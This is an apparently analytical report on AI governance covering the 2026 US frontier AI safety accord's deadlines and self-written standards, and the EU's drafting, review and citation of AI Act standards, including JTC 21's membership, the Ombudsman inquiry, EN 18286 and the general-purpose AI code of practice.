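On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced AI models. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and covers safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the terms as "police yourselves".

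The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They must announce a plan for technical controls and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

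Reuters' account of the White House statement identifies no outside body that will write or approve these standards. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, there may be six sets of standards written without a public enquiry or a committee where rivals and consumer groups could object.

The companies also choose the auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that audits have no completion deadline. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard without having the authority to call that standard too weak. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the gap she points to is real.

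Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance. The minimum standards are due the same day, so a committee that meets on time may have little to review except a new document.

A court could hardly review the standards directly. Federal law lets people challenge an agency's final action, and since *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court has required that the action have legal consequences. A company's internal rule is not agency action, and a voluntary accord creates no legal duty. The public also has no legal right to read a private company's internal standards. Freedom of information requests cover only records that federal agencies hold, and agencies can withhold trade secrets.

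In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government was not publishing a separate text, a new voluntary framework for frontier models. A rival cannot show that a standard favours the largest companies without reading it.

Voluntary standards could still become enforceable indirectly. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives customers about its practices, which would include falsely claiming to meet the accord's standards. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that negotiates with the companies (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the agency may be reluctant to embarrass the accord's signatories. If the six companies agreed on a shared standard to keep smaller rivals out of the market, the principle in *Allied Tube* could apply, but standards that each company wrote alone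 would involve no agreement.

California's law offers the most concrete route. According to Baker Botts, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote its accord standards into that framework, the state's attorney general could penalise it for breaking them, but not for setting them too low.

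## Who writes the AI standards, and what the Ombudsman found

JTC 21, which drafts the AI standards for CEN and CENELEC, does not publish a list of its members, so outsiders have trouble finding out who is on it. Two estimates from early 2025 disagree about whether industry has a majority. In the United States, by contrast, a firm that suspects its rivals of rigging a standard can sue and demand their emails.

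### Two counts of the committee

The first estimate comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying. The group searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part in JTC 21, and found 143.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
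| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% for industry includes consultants as well as company representatives. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European firms had one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The second estimate comes from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 asking experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the committee. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. The Commission did not give an exact share or a response rate when it described them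 to the European Ombudsman.

Both results could be accurate. In January 2025 JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), so the campaign group had missed at least 57. It found 78 people who worked for a company or consultancy. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, the share doing so would be 39% if none of the missing 57 did and about 68% if all of them did. People who mention their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, since a consultant can win clients that way and a civil servant gains little.

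The questionnaire may also have missed people. Suppose 110 of the 200 experts work for companies and consultancies, and 44 of them reply, along with 54 of the other 90. Then 55% of the answers come from outside industry, although 55% of the experts work in industry. This would not be surprising, because experts from outside industry have more reason to answer a survey on inclusiveness.

The label "independent" could matter even more, because a self-employed consultant who works for technology companies could honestly choose it. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count did so, the share of experts from outside industry would rise from 45% to 62% with no change in the committee's membership.

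The Commission has relied on both accounts of the membership. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire. It had no official statistics either time. The membership list its officials can access shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

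Civil society made up 9% of the people in the first count. The questionnaire does not conflict with this, because it reached "more than half" only by adding public authorities, academics and independents to civil society. Those groups do not necessarily want the same things as consumer groups.

### Influence beyond headcount

The Commission left the third European standards body, ETSI, out of its AI request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI. CEN and CENELEC admit experts through national standards bodies. But Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each one if it pays the fees.

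One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries making similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Dornier also remembered experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. These recollections, collected by a campaign group, do not show how often this happens. But participants would find it hard to notice, because they hear only a speaker's name and country in meetings. Consultants do not have to declare publicly which clients they represent, and some sources suggested that large companies hire them in countries where they have no office.

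A firm can shape a standard without having many employees on the committee. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standardisation for a long time, explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A firm that already has an internal policy can submit it and establish the starting point for the draft. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the firm has to change.

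Since October 2025, a smaller group of people may have had more say over the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes measures that CEN and CENELEC's technical board adopted to speed up late standards. The board asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. The board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

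Some experts raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. The board had good reason to hurry, but choosing people who are already active favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting. Skipping the final vote also means that national bodies lose a chance to reject a text that changed after the enquiry.

### Consumer, union and small-business groups

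The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that companies might neglect. According to the European Commission, all four follow JTC 21, but their levels of involvement differ greatly. The grants in the table are annual averages for all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
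| ANEC | Consumers | Experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

SBS has the most prominent position because it leads Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These include EN 18286, the first AI standard the Commission cited. The group's members agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025. A working group's leader runs the meetings and is expected to stay neutral, so SBS can influence the agenda but has no right to decide the content.

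Thresholds like those in the hiring and emergency-call examples would come from other groups. Working Group 3 is drafting the standard on bias, and Working Group 4 is drafting the one on accuracy and robustness. The Commission did not list any of the four organisations as leading either group.

In earlier work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. The Commission replies that clearly more experts on consumers, workers and fundamental rights are taking part than for other product safety laws. It also pays for outside experts through separate grants. Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit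 Algorithm Audit.

Even a few such experts can help to prevent a technically inadequate standard. In October 2025 ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. An expert using such a checklist could have asked the drafters of the emergency-call standard whose voices were in the recordings, and a sincere committee would probably have added recordings of children and people with strong accents. A single consumer expert would have a harder time opposing the requirement for five million past job applications, because its supporters would have a financial reason to keep it and could outnumber her.

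BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that EU law bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Under the consumer organisation's proposal, JTC 21 could specify how to measure the gap between well-qualified men and women, but not how large a gap is acceptable. Legislators or the Commission would have to set that limit, which they have so far avoided doing.

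### How to show that someone bent a clause

Even an accurate list of members would not be enough to prove capture. A committee made up almost entirely of companies could write a fair standard, especially if its members compete with each other, and a balanced committee could accept a biased clause because only one firm understood its effect. In the cigarette test case, the Court of Justice similarly held that industry participation alone did not make the rule invalid.

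JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's office in Dublin, and Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether this was a conflict of interest. The European Commission answered that national bodies take turns to host and choose the venue, and that a university in Bath hosted the next plenary. Meeting at a company's office may make it easier to build relationships, but it does not show that anyone changed the text of a standard.

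An investigator looking into the job-application standard would start with the draft in which the five million figure first appeared, and the comment that led to it. If the largest provider made that comment without giving a technical reason, and knew that its nearest rival could not meet the figure, the evidence of capture would be strong.

Standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. If an early draft says that providers shall test an emergency-call system on children's voices, and a later one says that they should, a provider can skip the test and still conform to the later version. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards built on best practice to enforceable requirements. An investigator could also count changes from "shall" to "should" and check whether they followed comments from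 the same firms.

There can be an innocent reason for softer wording, such as that no suitable recordings of children exist. The reasons given in the minutes therefore matter as much as the change itself. The table shows who can see each type of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | When a clause changed | Committee members; the Commission, on request; the public sees only the enquiry draft and the final text |
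| Comments and the responses to them | Who wanted the change, and why | Committee members and a few Commission officials |
| Minutes | Who objected, and how the group settled the point | Committee members and a few Commission officials |
| Experts' employers and clients | Who stood to gain | No complete public record; the internal platform lists only the national body |
| Firms' own data | Whether a threshold suited one product | The firms |

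Once the Commission has cited the standard, members of the public can request the final text and compare it with the enquiry draft. This would show changes made after the draft, but not who asked for them. If the five million figure was added before the enquiry, the comparison would not show that it had been added.

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes their code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal anyone's identity or affiliation. In the fuller text, which appears in the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the ban applies only when participants use information that is not in the official minutes and have no prior consent. Even so, one participant from a non-profit believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

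The Commission points out that anyone interested can register with a national body and ask to join the work. A researcher who joined would have access to the minutes, but the same rules would bar her from publishing the working documents as evidence.

The interviews in *Bias baked in* describe how firms can gain influence through coordinated experts and ready-made policies. They do not identify a clause that changed as a result, so they are evidence that capture is possible and easy to hide, but weak evidence that it has happened in an AI standard.

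### From the complaint to the inquiry

Before it complained, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission on 12 May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It also sent the Commission a paper in which an external lawyer argued that the drafting process must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles.

On 16 July 2025, before the Commission had answered the request, the group complained to the European Ombudsman. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested modelling these changes on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies.

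On 28 August the Commission replied to the request for documents, saying that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider but did not, so no court has examined that answer. The answer could be open to challenge, because the Commission later said that five AI Office officials and a few colleagues can open JTC 21's folders on the internal platform. Lawyers could argue about whether the Commission "holds" a document that its officials can read on someone else's website.

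Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners in January that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, including *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

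She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations, the results of any interim reviews of the drafts, and the records of the inclusiveness task group.

### The Commission's reply

In February 2026 the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the standard-setting process, but refused to apply the rules for expert groups to it. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission argued would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise.

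That is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule, but not against requiring disclosure, since an engineer can state who employs her and remain on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Both bodies sell standards, so they have a plausible commercial reason to withhold a nearly finished draft, but it is harder to see how a list of employers would reduce their sales. The Commission had also cited the protection of personal data, but CEN and CENELEC could publish how many experts each company sends without naming anyone.

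The Commission also argued that the 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these are not part of EU law. It said it must refuse to release them when doing so would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its monitoring role and supplying documents, including some it had obtained from the standards bodies. But she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies and how it would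 handle requests for such documents.

Minutes released during drafting could help a small firm challenge the figure of five million at the enquiry. If the Commission released them only after citation, they could still support a lawsuit, but providers would already benefit from the presumption of conformity.

### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them.

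The finding is useful evidence in the dispute over how closely the Commission must check a standard, because an independent official who had asked to inspect the interim reviews concluded that the checking went beyond form. It does not settle what the law requires, which is for the courts to decide. It also leaves open how many technically inadequate standards the review would catch, because an ombudsman examines administration and does not test AI systems.

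The Ombudsman's findings offer less reassurance about capture than a comparison with the AI Act might suggest. Anjinho's remaining concern was transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested how. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC. Under the 2012 regulation, they must send it any draft standard it asks for. Its AI request also requires them to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and societal groups to take part. The Commission could ask them to include the number of experts per employer in these reports, and make publishing those figures a condition of its next request. They could decline a request with that condition, but they would risk losing the work to common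 specifications.

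## How the Commission has reviewed AI standards so far

The Ombudsman's finding of "meaningful substantive review" is based on a short record. The Commission has checked the draft AI standards together, rejected an existing international standard and cited one finished standard, EN 18286. It has also approved a code of practice for general-purpose AI models under a looser procedure.

### The February 2025 review

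In February 2025, about two months before the standards were first due, the Commission reviewed all the drafts at once. About a dozen officials from its digital department and Joint Research Centre sent comments, using the HAS consultants' checklist. The drafters had some idea of what to expect, because the Joint Research Centre had published a brief in 2024 on the characteristics that AI Act standards should have.

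The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards worked together.

A draft standard can give too little detail. If it told suppliers to test a system "under realistic conditions", the emergency-call supplier could decide that recordings of adult native speakers were realistic enough. Scope can also be a problem. When a draft mixes legal duties with general advice on good AI development, firms cannot tell which clauses give them the presumption of conformity.

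Faults in how standards work together are harder to spot than faults within a single standard. Suppose the robustness standard lets each provider set its error limit through risk management, while the risk management standard treats any system that passes the robustness test as safe enough. Each standard looks sensible by itself, but together they set no limit. A consultant who assessed only one could easily miss this, so reviewing all the drafts together was a good idea.

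These problems go beyond the missing annex lines that standards writers complain about, and the officials raised them before any text had legal effect. But the Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many faults it found or which would have prevented citation. The officials also reviewed documents without testing AI systems, so they could notice that a draft left out children's voices, but probably not that a 95% pass mark was too low for a busy emergency centre.

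### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the quality management standard for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and a different overall objective. Adopting it could have saved JTC 21 time, since it had existed since 2023 and firms could already get certified against it.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". An organisation following the standard sets objectives for its use of AI and then looks for anything that could make the outcome better or worse than it expects. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

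The emergency-call system shows how much a firm's own assessment of a risk can differ from the AI Act's. Its supplier discovers that the system wrongly ranks 40% of calls from children and people with strong accents. Better training recordings would cost €400,000. Few callers ever learn that software ranked their call, so the supplier expects one legal claim a year, costing about €50,000, and no lost contracts. The firm could accept this risk under its own objectives. Under the Act the risk is serious, because errors are common for these callers and a late ambulance can kill. The Act requires the supplier to reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, however few claims it expects.

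The contrast would be less stark in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. A conscientious supplier would therefore have recorded the danger to callers. But the supplier decides which risks are acceptable, and it can leave out any of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. An auditor could therefore certify the supplier even if the supplier never bought the new recordings.

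ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also have different objectives. The standard helps an organisation manage AI responsibly in pursuit of its own goals, while Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, including procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities.

The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest sign that it reviews the substance of standards as well as their form. The standard already had international support and would have been ready well before the deadline, but the Commission objected to what it would let firms do. The replacement took until July 2026, and firms that had already paid for ISO certification now have to meet another set of requirements.

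### Officials instead of consultants

For AI, the Commission relies on its own staff instead of HAS consultants, though it can still hire consultants where it lacks expertise. By February 2026, seven Commission officials had registered as counsellors in JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

Commission officials know what the AI Act is meant to achieve and can warn a standards committee early about problems in a draft. The Commission says that rejections and repeated revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants. Unlike consultants, who may work for firms in the same industry, officials have no private clients. They are also better placed to judge questions such as how much bias a hiring tool may show, because the Commission must answer for their decisions to Parliament and the courts.

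On the other hand, the officials have spent years explaining the Act to the committee. They will find it harder to reject a clause if a working group followed their advice on it. Their colleagues in the AI Office will also supervise many of the systems that firms build to these standards. The Commission could reduce the problem by giving the final assessment to officials who never attended JTC 21's meetings, perhaps from the Joint Research Centre.

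The other weakness is a lack of specialist knowledge. A dozen officials have to cover everything from cybersecurity to human oversight, and none of them may know much about a subject like speech recognition in noisy calls. For the emergency-call standard, the contractor that supplied HAS consultants could have looked for one with that expertise. This gap could also matter in court, since the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal in the Munich microscope case partly because its experts lacked the relevant knowledge. For the standards on accuracy and robustness, it would make sense for an outside specialist to work alongside the officials.

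### The October 2025 decision to speed up drafting

CEN and CENELEC wanted the AI standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, so in October 2025 they decided that a small group should finish six late drafts and that a draft could skip the final vote if the enquiry result was positive.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. Normally, JTC 21 works through the comments from the enquiry and revises the draft before the vote. If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with those comments in the next version of the standard.

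An equality body might point out during the enquiry that the bias test for hiring tools hides the gap between well-qualified men and women. In the normal procedure, the drafters would have to consider the comment before the final vote, and a national body that disliked their answer could vote against the text. In the faster procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the test unchanged. If the Commission then cited the standard, firms could still get the presumption of conformity even though the defect was on record.

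The correction could take years to have any effect. The Commission often lets firms keep using the old version of a standard for a while after it cites a new one. For example, it updated its list of consumer-product standards in April 2026, and according to Intertek's *EU updates harmonised standards*, firms can use the replaced versions until October 2027. If JTC 21 took two years to write a new bias standard, the Commission took three months to cite it, and the old version stayed valid for another 18 months, firms could rely on the faulty test for almost four years after its publication.

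The change also affects how national bodies should vote. A body that likes most of a draft would normally approve it and send comments on the clauses it wants changed. Under the faster procedure, those comments cannot improve the first version. A body can force a correction only by voting against the whole draft, which few will want to do when firms are waiting for it.

CEN and CENELEC have a reasonable defence for skipping the vote. Anyone can still comment during the enquiry, and when the two bodies made the decision, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so an imperfect standard may have seemed better than none. But legislators have since postponed the first requirements by 16 months, which removes much of the reason for the decision.

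If a draft does skip it, the Commission's assessment becomes the last check before the standard gains legal effect. Officials with access to JTC 21's documents could review the unanswered comments for any that describe a breach of the Act. They could then propose restrictions on the clauses concerned, but could not rewrite them.

### EN 18286, the first cited AI standard

EN 18286 went through a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

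| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | – |
| Formal approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 224 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 31 |
| The Commission cites it | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

The standard explains how a provider of high-risk AI should set up and run a quality management system, the procedures by which a firm controls its own work. Article 17 requires these procedures to cover matters such as design, testing, data management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and managers' responsibilities.

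Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to the Act. The law firm CMS, in its commentary *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, expects auditors and authorities to use the annex to check whether a firm's quality system covers the relevant obligations. A mistake in the annex could therefore make the presumption of conformity broader than the text justifies.

By citing EN 18286, the Commission has in effect taken the position that the presumption of conformity in Article 40 extends to Article 17, since the citation would otherwise achieve little. No court has confirmed this reading, and governments that disagree have until 7 January 2027 to sue.

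The officials must also have adapted or set aside the checklist's rule that requirements should apply to the product and not to the firm.

#### Whether 94 days was unusually fast

Submitting and citing a finished standard took about 14 months on average, according to the Commission's 2025 evaluation, but three months for EN 18286. Recent citations in other sectors also took, or may have taken, longer than for EN 18286. The table gives upper and lower limits for how long these citations took because a standard's number includes only its year of publication.

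| Standard | Subject | Cited | Time to citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for AI | October 2026 | 94 days from adoption |
| EN ISO 13408-1:2024 | Sterile processing of medical products | October 2024 | Under 10 months |
| EN 14988:2017+A2:2024 | Children's high chairs | April 2026 | At least 15 months |
| EN 12196:2023 | Gymnastic horses | April 2026 | At least 27 months |

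The medical example comes from a European Commission decision (2024). The high chairs and gymnastic horses come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/901* (2026), which also replaced an older list of consumer-product standards. Some of that wait may therefore have been due to the change of list rather than careful assessment.

The Commission may have checked EN 18286 thoroughly even though it cited the standard quickly. Officials had followed the standard for years and reviewed an early draft in February 2025, so they could have settled many of their questions before the final text arrived. A quality management standard is also easier to assess than a bias test, since it sets few technical limits.

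The Official Journal usually reveals little about how thorough an assessment was. For example, a European Commission (2026) decision on devices that stop fuel tanks from overfilling describes the assessment in two sentences.

#### Praise and limits

Most of the praise for EN 18286 comes from organisations with a stake in it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything" and promises companies a clearer route to showing conformity. When it announced the standard's approval, CEN-CENELEC also told consumers to expect stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC, a consumer group, took part in the drafting, which is some evidence against capture, since such a group has little reason to support a text that mainly serves large providers.

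BSI, the British standards body, sells EN 18286 and in July 2026 described it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That was wrong at the time, because the Commission did not cite the standard until October. The description is still too broad, because a quality management standard gives no presumption on accuracy, robustness or human oversight. A small firm that believed it could think it had met many more of the Act's requirements than it had.

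The main limit of a quality system is that a well-run firm can still make a bad product. The emergency-call supplier could have written test procedures, signed approvals and complete records, and still test only on adult native speakers. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the German body responsible for assessing its quality system, kept approving that system. The case shows how little a quality system can reveal about the product, though it does not show a fault in any standard, because PIP deceived its inspectors.

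AI providers will often have less supervision than PIP did. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own quality system without an outside inspector.

EN 18286 could still help expose defects in other standards. Article 17 requires providers to have a system to monitor their products after sale. If the emergency-call supplier compared its rankings with what ambulance crews found, and broke the results down by age and accent, it could discover that the robustness test was inadequate. How useful this is depends on whether providers look for such differences or only count complaints.

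### The remaining standards

By late October 2026, the other nine areas in the Commission's request, from risk management to conformity assessment, still had no cited standard.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements start to apply. Some drafts may well miss that date.

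Skipping the final vote could make up much of the delay. An enquiry normally lasts 12 weeks, so handling comments, voting and finishing the text took about 170 of the 255 days between the start of EN 18286's enquiry and its adoption. During that time the drafters can act on criticism from people who did not take part in the drafting, but a committee under pressure might see it as the easiest time to cut.

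The Commission could also face a bottleneck if several standards arrive in spring 2027, because the same small group of officials would have to assess them all at once. Reading them together would help the officials find gaps between the texts, as it did in February 2025, but would leave less time for each. These standards also raise questions that EN 18286 mostly does not cover, such as how many errors are acceptable and how to measure bias. The smooth citation of EN 18286 is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission will handle a standard whose threshold is too lax.

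### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting and published their names. Around 1,000 people took part in the consultations, and model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could harm society on a large scale.

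Article 56 of the AI Act, as it stood in 2025, required the Commission and the AI Board to assess whether the code covered the Act's obligations for model developers, and to publish their conclusion. The AI Board consists of one representative from each Member State. Both found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, 22 days after its publication and one day before the obligations began to apply. The Commission's AI Office had organised the drafting and seen each version, so it was already familiar with the code.

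A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore find that a developer had broken the Act without first having to rebut a presumption. Developers that do not follow the code must use other adequate means to show that they comply.

In practice the code gives signatories more protection than this suggests. The Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on these models took effect (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

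| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Experts who join through national standards bodies | Experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| Who assesses the text | The Commission, with the standards bodies | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Test | Whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover | Whether it covers the Act's obligations for model developers |
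| Effect of approval | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Formal objection by a government | Yes | No |
| Access to the text | Sold by standards bodies; available on request after citation | Free online |

National governments have a bigger role in approving a code than in an ordinary citation, because their representatives on the AI Board assess it too. But a government that finds a defect later cannot use the formal objection procedure and would have to persuade the Commission to have the code revised.

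The test is also easier to pass because a text can cover an obligation without being precise about how to meet it. Commitment 8 of the code, for instance, requires developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk within the company among four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is effective. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

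Almost 15 months after the Commission judged the code adequate, it published a study of how to interpret this commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the four roles because that is where "the need for clarification is greatest". It gives developers a detailed checklist and sets priorities for implementing the commitment. An assessor using the HAS checklist, which calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, would probably have raised the problem earlier.

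There is a good argument for vaguer wording here, because nobody has decades of experience with the risks of these models and a precise test written in 2025 could have been out of date within a year. The study also shows that the Commission can add detail later without reopening the code. But developers had to sign the code and organise their safety work before they had this guidance.

Firms could also capture a voluntary code in a way that they could not capture a standards committee. On a committee, a firm gains influence by sending experts and proposing text. With a voluntary code, it can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission wanted the leading developers to take part, so the experts drafting the code had a reason to avoid requirements that would drive them away. This does not prove that anyone weakened a particular clause, but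 comparing the successive public drafts shows which commitments became softer.

The code is meant to apply until harmonised standards exist for these models. If the Commission requests such standards, developers could propose the code as the first draft, much as firms already submit their internal policies to JTC 21. The Commission would then have to judge whether wording it had accepted as covering the Act's obligations also satisfied those obligations.
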